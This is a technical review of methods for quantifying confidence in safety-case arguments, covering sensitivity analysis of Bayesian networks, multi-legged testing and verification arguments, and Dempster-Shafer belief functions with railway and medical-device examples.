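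The curve can bend sharply when the observation is rare. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues use a fictitious medical network in which a brain tumor or raised blood calcium can each cause a coma. The output is the probability of a tumor in a patient who has raised calcium but is not in a coma. They vary the probability of a coma in patients with raised calcium and no tumor. At the original value of 0.8, the output is 12.5%. Lowering the value to 0.6 gives 6.7%, and raising it to 0.95 or 1 gives 36% or 100%, respectively. A linear estimate based on the slope at 0.8 would give only 23% at 1.

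These functions never change direction, so the lowest and highest outputs always occur at the two ends of an entry's plausible range. According to *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012), a very small number of passes through the network can provide their constants for every entry at once.

### Doubling each doubt

One way to rank the inputs is to double each doubt in turn. This assumes that experts' errors are proportional to their doubts, so a 1% doubt might really be 2% and a 30% doubt might be 60%. The table shows the results for the printed version of the test-oracle network, where the doubt after a pass is 0.210% before any input is changed. It also gives the size of each slope.

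| Input | Printed value | Doubled value | Doubt after a pass | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect system passes under a bad oracle | 30% | 60% | 0.369% | 0.005 |
| Specification is wrong | 1% | 2% | 0.364% | 0.153 |
| System is wrong if the specification is wrong | 50% | 100% | 0.363% | 0.003 |
| System is wrong if the specification is correct | 1% | 2% | 0.269% | 0.059 |
| Incorrect system passes under a correct oracle | 5% | 10% | 0.260% | 0.010 |
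| Oracle is bad if the specification is correct | 2.45% | 4.9% | 0.219% | 0.004 |

The first three results are almost equal because the three inputs belong to the same scenario, in which the specification is wrong, the system is wrong as a result, and a bad oracle passes it. This scenario accounts for 73% of the remaining doubt. Its probability is a product, so doubling any factor doubles it. Another 24% comes from cases where the specification and the oracle are both correct but the tests miss a fault.

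The slopes give a very different ranking. The slope for the specification is about 29 times the slope for the bad-oracle entry, because a slope compares equal absolute changes. Adding one percentage point doubles the doubt about the specification but hardly changes a probability of 30%. Neither method uses what people know about the inputs. If experts can give a plausible range for each input, ranking by the swing is better. Otherwise, doubling is a reasonable substitute.

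The suspect entry also affects the ranking. If its value is 30/35, doubling it would take it above 1, and raising it to 1 increases doubt from 0.51% to 0.58%. Doubling the doubt about the specification instead increases doubt to 0.94%, so the specification ranks first by a wide margin.

The network also ranks the oracle and the specification in the opposite order from the argument diagram. In the diagram's average, the oracle has the lowest confidence and so offers the largest gain, 2.7 percentage points against 0.3 for the specification. In the network, certainty about the specification would reduce doubt after a pass to 0.057%, while a guarantee that the oracle is correct would reduce it to 0.076%. The two models use different numbers for the oracle, but they also treat the specification differently, as one of three separate items in the average and as something that affects everything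 else in the network.

### Changing several entries together

Errors in a network's tables often occur together. The same person may have chosen all the numbers, and someone too optimistic about the specification may also be too optimistic about the oracle. Doubling the doubt about the specification adds 0.15 percentage points to the doubt after a pass, and doubling the bad-oracle entry adds 0.16. Doubling both gives 0.68%, compared with 0.52% if the effects simply added up. Doubling all three inputs at the top of the table gives 1.29%, about six times the starting value, although no single change doubles it.

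A two-way analysis captures such an interaction for one pair of entries. The output is still a ratio, but the numerator and denominator each contain a term for the product of the two entries, so the function has eight constants instead of four. According to *The YODO algorithm* (2023), a function of $n$ entries generally needs $2^{n+1}$ constants. The test-oracle network has 13 free entries and therefore 78 pairs, and one function of all 13 would need 16,384 constants. A computer could handle this for a network this small, but nobody could read the result. Van der Gaag and colleagues say that analysts rarely vary more than two entries at once, partly because of the running time and partly because the results are hard to draw and interpret.

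Some questions can be answered with less computation. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) examines which changes would bring an output to a required value. If all the changes are within one variable's table, finding the best combination takes little more computation than finding a single change. That would help with the four entries for the test result, but not with an error that affects both the specification and the oracle.

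The analyst can also give every entry a distribution of plausible values, then repeatedly draw a complete set of values at random and calculate the output. The spread of outputs shows how much the conclusion could change. Early experiments of this kind suggested that Bayesian networks were quite insensitive to errors in their numbers, but van der Gaag and colleagues report that later analyses of real networks found some very high sensitivities. They also point out that the spread alone does not show which entries caused it.

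Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, address this by dividing the variance of the output among the uncertain entries. They treat all these entries as extra variables in the network and calculate Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variance each entry causes, alone or in combination with others. On a set of benchmark networks, the Sobol indices could differ significantly from the one-at-a-time results. The method still needs a distribution for each entry, and experts who struggled to give one number may not do better when asked for a range. For a safety argument with a few dozen important inputs, a sensible compromise is to run the one-at-a-time analysis, look for inputs that belong to the same scenario, and then change those together.

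### Testing and verification as two legs

Besides testing software, developers can verify it by using logic to prove that it meets its specification. Engineers call each of these lines of argument a leg, and some safety standards have recommended two, on the theory that one may hold if the other fails. The test-oracle network adapts an earlier model of a two-legged argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007) built that model in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* to find out how much the second leg adds.

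The top claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. The model has six variables. One is the system's true probability of failure, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The others are whether the specification is correct, the oracle is correct, the tests found any failures, the verification succeeded, and the assessor accepts the claim. The specification influences the system, the oracle and the verification, so a mistake in it can affect both the testing and verification legs.

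Littlewood and Wright study the case in which testing finds no failures and verification succeeds. They cautiously assume that a bad oracle never reports a failure and that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification. With a correct oracle, a system whose failure probability is $s$ gets through $n$ tests without failure with probability $(1-s)^n$. Even when the specification is correct, verification can wrongly reject a perfect system or accept an imperfect one. The model has 12 parameters, and Littlewood and Wright derive a formula for the doubt rather than only calculating it numerically with software.

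Their first calculation shows how much the shared mistake matters. It assumes that the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, that verification is infallible when the specification is correct, and that the system has passed 4,602 tests. With a perfect oracle and no other information about the system, that many tests would justify 99% confidence in the claim. Under these fixed assumptions, the remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

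A second set of examples uses a moderate positive association between the specification being correct and the oracle being correct. The two have the same probability of being correct, shown in the first column. The last column gives the product of the doubts from the two legs.

| Specification and oracle each correct | Doubt, verification only | Doubt, testing only | Doubt, both legs | Product of the two doubts |
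|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 23% | 20% | 19% | 4.6% |

Adding verification to testing removes about a sixth of the doubt in the first row and very little in the last. An assessor who multiplied the doubts would report 0.9% instead of 6.2% in the first row. The relative error would be largest where the assumptions were strongest.

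Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, which they mention in their abstract. Each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. They describe the association between specification and oracle as positive, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they print give a covariance of −0.075. With those probabilities, the oracle is correct 38% of the time when the specification is correct and 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, which is the reverse of what one would expect from an oracle derived from the specification.

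Recalculating with the printed probabilities reproduces the reported 4.5%. If the covariance is +0.075 and nothing else changes, testing alone leaves a doubt of 12.9%, verification alone still leaves 12.0%, and both together leave 9.1%. The second leg then removes about a quarter of the doubt. Two legs can still be worth having, but the large improvement depends on an association that real projects are unlikely to have.

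### When good results lower confidence

In some of Littlewood and Wright's examples, favorable evidence makes the claim less credible. In one, the assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.58% to 66.80% after the system completes 17,921 tests without a failure.

This happens because the assessor expected some failures. The assessor was almost sure that the specification and the oracle were correct, and believed that the system would then fail about four times in 10,000. That rate would comfortably satisfy the claim, but it would also produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. If the specification and the oracle were correct, the chance of seeing no failures was only about 0.7%. A bad oracle would produce a perfect record every time, so the probability that the oracle is bad rises from 0.6% to 47%. In this model a bad oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, so the probability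 that the specification is wrong also rises, from 0.4% to 33%. The assessor expects a system with a wrong specification to fail about a third of the time.

A second leg can do similar harm. In another example, confidence in the top claim starts at 80.01% and rises to 96.59% after successful verification alone, or to 99.96% after 10,006 failure-free tests alone. With both it is 96.71%, so adding verification to the tests increases doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. Successful verification was certain if the specification was wrong but unlikely if it was correct, because the assessor thought that perfect systems were rare and that verification almost never accepted an imperfect one. The good result therefore increases doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. Removing the verification leg would raise confidence in the top claim, so the loss from removing it is negative.

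Littlewood and Wright found these examples with a numerical search. They accept that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, and they don't say whether real experts would hold them. Their cautious assumptions also make the effect stronger, since in practice a bad oracle would sometimes report false failures. Still, the pattern is familiar from other fields, such as auditing, where an auditor who finds no errors in a large set of accounts may start to question the audit.

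Evidence raises confidence in a claim only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In the first example, a perfect test record was about 120 times as likely if the claim was false as if it was true, so it lowered confidence in the claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's network, a correct system passes with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 13.70%. Even if a bad oracle passed every incorrect system, the probability for an incorrect system would rise only to 38%, so passing the tests would still support the claim. An analyst should compare these two probabilities for each important piece of evidence before calculating its gain or loss.

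The effect also depends on the claim. Littlewood and Wright prove that, in their model, failure-free testing can never lower confidence that the system is perfect, because a perfect system never fails a test. Such testing can lower confidence in a claim that allows some failures, because a system can satisfy that claim and still be expected to fail a few tests.

Changing the number of tests alters several table entries at once, so the rule that the output never changes direction does not apply. In several of Littlewood and Wright's graphs, doubt falls as failure-free tests accumulate and then rises very slightly. A sensitivity analysis that compared only the smallest and largest numbers of tests would miss this turning point.

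### Whether software can draw the network

Littlewood and Wright chose the variables and arrows by hand, and found no standard way to combine two one-leg models into a two-leg model. Doing this for an argument with several hundred nodes would take far longer, so other researchers have tried to generate the network from the argument diagram.

In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli build a Bayesian network for part of a safety argument for a NASA unmanned aircraft. The argument claims that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, which depends on the sensor, the specification and the program. Each source of uncertainty in the argument becomes a variable with five states, from very low to very high confidence. Each higher variable is distributed around a weighted average of those below it. They call building the network from the argument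 diagram and the list of uncertainties "potentially automatable". They leave open whether the network's independence assumptions are valid and how to handle dependence between legs of the argument.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, give a full set of rules for the conversion. Each goal in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram becomes a claim, each strategy becomes an inference rule, and each solution becomes evidence. Where the diagram goes straight from evidence to a claim, the method adds the missing inference rule as a variable of its own, so that somebody has to say how well, for example, testing supports that claim. A claim counts as true only if its inference rule and all its premises hold, which gives

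$$P(\text{claim}) \ge P(\text{rule}) \times P(\text{premise}_1) \times \cdots \times P(\text{premise}_n)$$

They ignore the cases in which a premise is false, because experts can rarely estimate confidence in those cases and because earlier networks sometimes left high confidence in a claim after a crucial premise had failed. This gives a lower limit on confidence, but the limit is safe only if the premises are independent or tend to be true together. If the premises tend to exclude each other, the true value could be below the limit.

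In their example, the limit is 0.81 for a system with two hazards. It drops to 0.08 when the evidence about one hazard is missing, which they represent by setting a table entry to 0.1. A sensitivity analysis then colors the network by importance, and the claim with the missing evidence correctly stands out. This is an easy test because the formula is the confidence product, whose slope is always highest for the lowest input. Here, the slope for the missing evidence is about nine times the next highest. The analyst also already knew where the evidence was missing when entering 0.1.

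The rules also fit poorly with multi-legged arguments. If testing and verification are separate premises, the formula requires both to hold, so adding a second leg can only reduce the limit. An author can avoid this by attaching both items of evidence to one claim, but must then supply a single number for their combined support, which is what Littlewood and Wright's model was meant to estimate.

Nešić and colleagues consider an automatic tool essential for industry to adopt the method, because real safety cases are huge. Diemert and Weber's estimate of 14 hours for an average case supports this concern. The estimate also treats the argument as a simple tree, so it leaves out the time needed to find connections between branches.

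Bloomfield and Rushby reject fully automatic conversion of the diagram into a network. In their test-oracle example, the diagram has no link from the specification to the oracle, so an automatically generated network would also lack one. If the oracle kept its overall 96.6% chance of being correct but no longer depended on the specification, doubt after a pass would be 0.09% instead of 0.21%. That error is about as large as the effect of doubling the most important input. No sensitivity analysis of the generated network would find it, because the analysis varies only the probabilities and keeps the links fixed.

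More recent work divides the task differently. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* takes its structure from the argument diagram and turns each link into a calculation with belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Where several sources support the same claim, the person writing the argument judges whether they are independent and chooses the formula accordingly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) instead builds its network from an analysis of what causes each of the system's hazards and from fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Experts then fill in the initial tables. This should capture physical causes that the argument diagram omits, although a fault tree of the product may not show that two items of evidence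 came from the same test team or equipment.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise building networks by hand only for steps with complex dependencies. This keeps the effort manageable, but somebody must first recognize those steps. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that just drawing the network should reveal them. A quicker first check is to ask, for each pair of subclaims, whether one mistake could make both false. One mistake could do this to the subclaims about the specification and the oracle, and an assessor can see that before choosing any probabilities.

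## A railway safety case scored with Dempster-Shafer belief functions

In the example of the proof and the tests, Hobbs and colleagues had 50% confidence in the proof because no expert had checked it. If ten experts had checked it and five had rejected it, 50% would again be a natural choice. A Bayesian network gives the proof the same probability in both situations, although an unchecked proof needs a review and a disputed one needs somebody to resolve the disagreement. Dempster-Shafer theory adds a second number that distinguishes the two situations. Six of the twelve techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed use this theory or a close relative.

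### Mass, belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster introduced what became Dempster-Shafer theory for statistical inference in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976. An assessor divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers. For a claim, mass can go to "true" (belief), "false" (disbelief) or "true or false" (uncertainty). The claim's plausibility is one minus the disbelief, which equals belief plus uncertainty.

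An assessor who knows nothing about the proof gives all the mass to uncertainty, so belief is 0 and plausibility is 1. If the experts split evenly, belief, disbelief and plausibility are all 0.5. Whenever uncertainty is zero, belief and plausibility are equal, and their shared value is an ordinary probability.

Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, distinguishes belief, which measures what the evidence supports, from plausibility, which measures what the evidence is merely compatible with. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, describe plausibility as the upper limit on the belief that new evidence could produce. If a claim has belief 0.4 and plausibility 0.8, new evidence could therefore leave its belief anywhere between the two. If both numbers are 0.4, more of the same evidence will not raise the belief.

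Audun Jøsang's opinion triangle plots the three shares of each assessment as a single point. The corners stand for complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. Ordinary probabilities lie on the edge between belief and disbelief, and the disputed proof is at the midpoint of that edge. The unchecked proof is at the uncertainty corner.

### Combining two items of evidence

Dempster's rule combines two independent items of evidence about the same claim. Suppose one item has belief 0.8, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.1, and the other has 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The rule multiplies each of the first item's three values by each of the second's, which gives nine products.

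| | Belief 0.05 | Disbelief 0.9 | Uncertainty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief 0.8** | 0.04 (for) | 0.72 (conflict) | 0.04 (for) |
| **Disbelief 0.1** | 0.005 (conflict) | 0.09 (against) | 0.005 (against) |
| **Uncertainty 0.1** | 0.005 (for) | 0.09 (against) | 0.005 (neither) |

If one item supports the claim and the other is uncertain, the product counts for the claim, because the uncertain item does not contradict it. If one item supports the claim and the other opposes it, the product counts as conflict. Here the products for the claim add up to 0.085, those against it to 0.185, and those in conflict to 0.725, which leaves 0.005 uncertain.

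Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by what remains, 1 − 0.725 = 0.275. The result is a belief of 0.31, a disbelief of 0.67 and an uncertainty of 0.02. In symbols, with $b$, $d$ and $u$ for the three shares and $K$ for the conflict,

$$b = \frac{b_1b_2 + b_1u_2 + u_1b_2}{1-K}, \qquad d = \frac{d_1d_2 + d_1u_2 + u_1d_2}{1-K}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{1-K}$$

where $K = b_1d_2 + d_1b_2$.

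The two items of evidence strongly contradict each other, yet their combined uncertainty is lower than that of either item alone. Anyone who saw only the combined result would think the evidence was nearly complete and leaned against the claim.

If neither item has any disbelief, there is no conflict, and the uncertainties multiply. The combined belief is then $1 - (1-b_1)(1-b_2)$, the same as under the product-of-doubts rule. For example, two items with a belief of 0.6 each give 0.84. Recording disbelief as a separate number therefore changes the result only when somebody finds evidence against a claim. Guiochet and colleagues assumed that evidence is never false, so they needed only one number per item, even though they defined their measure with belief functions.

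### When a claim needs every premise

Dempster's rule applies to items that bear on the same claim. Often, though, the items below a claim are different premises that must all be true for the claim to hold. The claim is then supported only where every premise is supported, and possible only where every premise is possible. So if the premises are independent, belief in the claim is the product of the beliefs in the premises, and its plausibility is the product of their plausibilities.

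Wheel slide protection keeps a train's wheels from locking when the train brakes on slippery rails. Suppose the claim that the protection works depends on two premises, that it detects a sliding wheel and that it releases the brake in time. Engineers have run only a few detection tests, all successful, so the assessor gives detection a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5. They have tested brake release thoroughly and found some late releases, so the assessor gives release a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.2.

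| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brake release | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top claim | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Top claim if detection were certain | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top claim if brake release were certain | 0.5 | 1 |

Detection has a larger gain in belief than brake release, 0.4 against 0.1. But it has no gain in plausibility, while brake release has a gain of 0.2. Missing evidence about detection keeps belief low, and evidence against brake release keeps plausibility low.

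With only one number per premise, an assessor might split the uncertainty evenly and have 75% confidence in detection and 80% in brake release. The product is 60%, and the gains are 0.2 for detection and 0.15 for brake release. The two problems now look similar in kind and size, although detection needs more tests and brake release needs a repair.

More tests could also lower the plausibility of the top claim, from 0.8 to 0.4 if they turned all the uncertainty about detection into disbelief. Making detection certain is the best outcome of further testing, so an analyst who reports only that gain leaves out the worst case.

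Sensitivity analysis also becomes harder to define. Raising a probability by 0.1 always lowers its complement by 0.1, but an extra 0.1 of belief can come from uncertainty or disbelief. Taking it from uncertainty raises the top claim's belief and leaves its plausibility unchanged, while taking it from disbelief raises both. An analyst who reports a slope for belief therefore has to say which of the other two shares changed.

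Cyra and Górski also include the reasoning step in the calculation, and call its justification the warrant. They multiply the belief and disbelief from the premises by the belief in the warrant. With a belief of 0.9 in the warrant, the braking claim has belief 0.36, disbelief 0.18 and uncertainty 0.46. A weak warrant therefore lowers both belief and disbelief in the conclusion and raises uncertainty. This is fairer than multiplying a single confidence value by 0.9, as in the unreachable-code example. With belief functions, belief in that claim would still drop to 0.895, but plausibility would stay at 1 because nobody has found evidence against it.

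Another choice is what a false premise implies. Cyra and Górski use the example of a health service that collects readings from patients' devices, where the claim is that the readings are reliable. If this requires both the device and its data connection to be reliable, a faulty connection is a reason to reject the claim. Another argument for the claim is that the device conforms to the European Medical Devices Directive. A device that does not conform may still give good readings, so non-conformity removes this argument but does not count against the claim. For such steps, Cyra and Górski set the conclusion's plausibility to 1 whatever the premises are, so a sensitivity analysis will show that evidence against a premise has no effect on that plausibility.

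### An argument built from railway standards

The European standard EN 50129 sets the conditions for accepting safety-related electronic signaling systems, including a safety case. It lists high-level safety objectives and recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level, a grade that reflects how much safety depends on a function. *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (Wang, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) points out that the standard does not explain how these techniques achieve the objectives. The standard recommends them because experts believed they worked.

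Wang and colleagues write out the missing reasoning as an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, using EN 50129 and its related standards. They then attach belief functions to the argument and survey safety experts to estimate the parameters. They use wheel slide protection to show how to apply the result to a particular system.

Because many products follow the same standard, one survey could supply the parameters for many safety cases, and each assessor would judge only the evidence for one product. That would remove many of the decisions that make these methods slow.

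However, the survey asks experts how much they trust techniques that the standard includes because experts already trusted them. A sensitivity analysis of the finished model would show which techniques the surveyed experts consider most important, but not which ones prevent accidents. Finding that out would require comparing the model's parameters with records of faults in systems developed with and without each technique.

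LAAS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* traces the work behind the model's rules from hazard analysis of robots that work with people, through the model by Guiochet and colleagues, to Wang's thesis. The laboratory hopes to help with systems such as autonomous vehicles, which have many uncertainties and no applicable standard. Those systems would lack a ready-made argument like the railway one, and fewer experts would have relevant experience.

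One problem for the thesis was that premises about the same statement can be complementary, each supplying something the others lack, or redundant, offering more than one route to the same conclusion. *D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment* sorts reasoning steps into three types by their effect on confidence. In *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, Wang, Guiochet and colleagues (2019) use Dempster's rule to derive formulas for steps with one, two and any number of premises.

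They also run a sensitivity analysis on the formulas as a preliminary validation of the method. This tests whether a formula behaves sensibly as its inputs vary, which is a different purpose from analysing a finished safety case. The simplest version of each of the two types illustrates this, with belief in one premise fixed at 0.8 and belief in the other varied from 0 to 1. If the claim needs both premises, belief in the claim rises from 0 to 0.8. If either premise is enough, it rises from 0.8 to 1. Most engineers would expect a swing of 0.8 for a necessary premise and 0.2 for a backup.

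Such a test is worth doing because it rules out useless formulas. But a formula that passes can still give the wrong answer for a real safety case, because the answer also depends on someone's decision about whether each set of premises is complementary or redundant. In this example, that decision changes the swing by a factor of four.

### Asking experts for two judgments

Few experts can directly state their belief and disbelief as numbers, such as 0.6 and 0.1. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* instead collects their decision about each lowest-level claim and their confidence in that decision, then converts these answers into belief functions. The paper uses a survey of safety experts as preliminary validation.

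Cyra and Górski collect the same two judgments in words. Their Decision scale has four values: acceptable, tolerable, opposable and rejectable. Their Confidence scale has six, from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". On this scale, confidence means how much of the relevant evidence the assessor has, rather than the probability that the claim is true. If $C$ is the Confidence value and $D$ the Decision value, both between 0 and 1, then

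$$\text{belief} = C D, \qquad \text{disbelief} = C(1-D), \qquad \text{uncertainty} = 1 - C$$

Suppose the evidence shows that a device meets the requirements of the medical directive, but it has not been formally certified. Cyra and Górski rate this "with very high confidence acceptable". With evenly spaced values, $C$ is 0.8 and $D$ is 1, so belief is 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.2. If substantial but incomplete evidence shows that the device misses one significant requirement, they choose "with high confidence opposable". $C$ is then 0.6 and $D$ is one-third, which gives a belief of 0.2, a disbelief of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.4.

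*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) improves how experts' answers are converted into numbers. It also expresses the link between premises and conclusion as logical statements and assigns a belief function to each one. According to Diemert and Weber, the expert gives every premise a direct parameter for its effect on the claim if true, and a reverse parameter for its effect if false.

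For a step with one premise, let $r$ be the belief that the claim is true if the premise is true, and $s$ the belief that the claim is false if the premise is false. If the premise has belief $b$ and disbelief $d$, Dempster's rule gives the claim a belief of $b\,r$ and a disbelief of $d\,s$, and the rest is uncertainty. For example, if the premise has belief 0.8, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.1, with $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.3$, the claim has belief 0.72, disbelief 0.03 and uncertainty 0.25.

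The reverse parameter $s$ addresses a limitation of the noisy-OR function, where failed tests can lower confidence no more than missing ones. It also replaces Cyra and Górski's choice between two kinds of step with a continuous scale. When $s$ is 0, a false premise has no bearing on the claim, and when it is 1, a false premise refutes the claim. The value of $s$ will hardly matter for a leaf with little disbelief, but it will matter a great deal if the evidence turns out to be unfavourable, so the analyst should vary $s$ together with the leaf's disbelief.

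For a case of about 350 nodes, Diemert and Weber count 1,716 decisions at worst for the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, and 735 with sensible defaults. They estimate that 735 decisions would take 26 hours, compared with 14 hours for a Bayesian network with noisy functions. Cyra and Górski had expected belief functions to be much easier to apply than Bayesian networks, but they had in mind networks with full probability tables, and their own method needs fewer parameters.

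The estimate of 26 hours may be too high. About 22 of those hours are for the leaves, because Diemert and Weber allow five minutes for each of two judgments per leaf. An expert who has just spent five minutes on the evidence may need only a few seconds to judge how complete it is. If the second judgment took 30 seconds, the total would be about 16 hours.

Another way to get the three shares is to count defeaters. In an example from *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), an argument starts with belief of 0.4, disbelief of 0.56 and uncertainty of 0.03. Ruling out 20 more defeaters raises belief to 0.73 and lowers disbelief to 0.24, while uncertainty stays at 0.03. Each defeater therefore accounts for about one-sixtieth of the total, whether it concerns a typing error or a missing brake. Because every defeater has the same effect, a sensitivity analysis of these counts cannot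 identify the most important one. The calculation also treats a defeater that hasn't been ruled out as evidence against the claim, although it may only be a question that nobody has examined yet.

### Numbers or ordered levels

*A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* criticizes the numbers that these schemes assign to experts' words as often being "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". An expert who chooses "very high" over "high" has ranked the two levels but has not said that they are 0.2 apart.

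Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore offer a purely qualitative alternative alongside their numerical method. It uses qualitative capacities, which assign each set of answers a level on an ordered scale instead of a number. Levels cannot be multiplied or added, so the calculation must compare them. When a claim needs several premises, the natural substitute for multiplying their values is to take the lowest level among them.

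If ten necessary premises are all acceptable with very high confidence, the numerical belief in the claim is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, whereas the substitute, which takes the lowest level, leaves it at "very high". The product may be too severe, especially if the premises tend to be true together, but taking the lowest level ignores the accumulation of small doubts, so a claim with a hundred such premises would score as well as a claim with one.

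Sensitivity analysis is also less informative with ordered levels, because only the weakest premise affects the result. If two premises tie for weakest, improving either alone changes nothing, so an analyst who changes one premise at a time would find no gain from any of them. Raising all the lowest-rated premises together solves this problem. The remaining advantage of ordered levels is that the ranking does not depend on arbitrary spacing between the rating words, though it still depends on the experts choosing the right words.

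### An experiment with students

Cyra and Górski tested how consistently people choose them. Graydon and Holloway found empirical assessments of only two of the twelve techniques they examined, including this one. The participants were 31 final-year master's students in information technology with a good background in logic, who attended a two-hour lecture about trust cases, Cyra and Górski's version of assurance cases. Cyra and Górski divided them into three groups, each of which tested one combination rule: the rule for alternative arguments for the same claim, the rule for premises that each cover part of a claim, or the rule for premises that are all necessary. They did not test their fourth rule, under which a false premise does not count against the claim, because it is similar to the rule for necessary premises.

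Each student received five short arguments. For each argument, the student saw ten different sets of ratings for the premises, or for the separate lines of argument, and rated the conclusion each time, for a total of 50 ratings. The students then repeated ten of these ratings so that Cyra and Górski could measure how far each student's second answer differed from the first. Cyra and Górski also compared the students' answers with the results of the formulas.

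They used only 24 of the 31 questionnaires. One student cheated, some did not finish, and others gave answers that made no sense, such as confidently accepting a conclusion after being told that its premises were confidently rejected.

The table gives root-mean-square differences, which weight large errors more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 is the distance between two neighboring words on the scale.

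| Rule | First answer against repeat, Confidence | First answer against repeat, Decision | Student against formula, Confidence | Student against formula, Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative arguments | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Premises that each cover a part | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Premises that are all necessary | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

When students repeated an assessment, their answers differed from their own earlier ones by 0.62 to 1.03 steps and from the formulas' results by 0.66 to 1.10 steps. Cyra and Górski conclude that the formulas were as accurate as the data allowed, since a formula cannot predict answers that the students did not give consistently.

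This comparison slightly favours the formulas, because the difference between two answers contains the random error of both, whereas the difference between an answer and a formula contains the random error of only one. If a student's errors are independent, a perfect formula would miss by only about 0.7 times the repeat difference. For the Confidence ratings of alternative arguments, that would be 0.73 steps, but the actual miss was 1.06 steps.

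Cyra and Górski also adjusted the numerical spacing of the words to make each formula fit these same answers, so the errors would probably be larger for other people. The experiment tested only whether the formulas agree with intuition. Students could be consistent, match the formula closely and still be wrong about how much the premises support the conclusion.

### Which rankings survive

The students rated conclusions, so the experiment does not directly measure how consistently an expert would rate a leaf. Experts reading real evidence may be more consistent than students, or they may have more to disagree about. An error of one step is still reasonable to test in a sensitivity analysis until someone measures how much experts' ratings vary.

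When a claim's premises are all necessary and all acceptable, they differ only on the Confidence scale, and the product rule gives the highest slope to the premise with the lowest rating. If the repeat difference is the largest in the table, 1.03 steps, and errors are independent and normally distributed, a single assessor will misorder two premises that are really one step apart about one time in six, and two that are really two steps apart about one time in forty.

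Finding the weakest of many premises is harder, because any of the others might get too low a rating by chance. Under the same assumptions, if one premise out of ten is really one step weaker than the other nine, it gets the lowest rating only 46% of the time. If it is two steps weaker, this rises to 86%. Averaging the ratings of four independent assessors would halve the random error, making a one-step gap as easy to detect as a two-step gap is for one assessor. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the assessors share, such as those caused by reading the same misleading test report.

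In the braking example, an error of one step on the Decision scale, or one-third, could change which premises limit the results. If the decision value for brake release fell from 0.8 to 0.47, its belief would drop below the 0.5 for detection, and brake release would limit both belief and plausibility. If the value rose to the maximum of 1, the evidence against brake release would disappear and nothing would limit plausibility. "Acceptable" and "rejectable" are three steps apart, so one-step errors will rarely hide the difference between them. An analyst can therefore trust the method to separate a premise with strong evidence against it from one that merely lacks evidence, but should not rely heavily on the order of premises one step apart.

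### When the sources conflict

Rating errors have much larger effects when two items contradict each other, and the choice of combination rule also matters more. The item with a belief of 0.8 and the item with a disbelief of 0.9 give the following results under different rules. The last two rows treat them as separate premises instead of two items about the same claim.

| Rule | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
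|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Yager's rule | 0.085 | 0.185 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Separate premises, both necessary | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Separate premises, either one enough | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Yager's rule forms the same nine products as Dempster's but adds the conflict to uncertainty instead of discarding it. Cyra and Górski use it for alternative arguments. They say that two opposing arguments with equal confidence leave a complete lack of confidence in the conclusion. With evenly spaced values, this is true only if both arguments are certain. For two opposing arguments that each have a Confidence value of 0.6, Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.24, a disbelief of 0.24 and an uncertainty of 0.52.

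Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so after discarding the conflict the rule assigns it 100% belief, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

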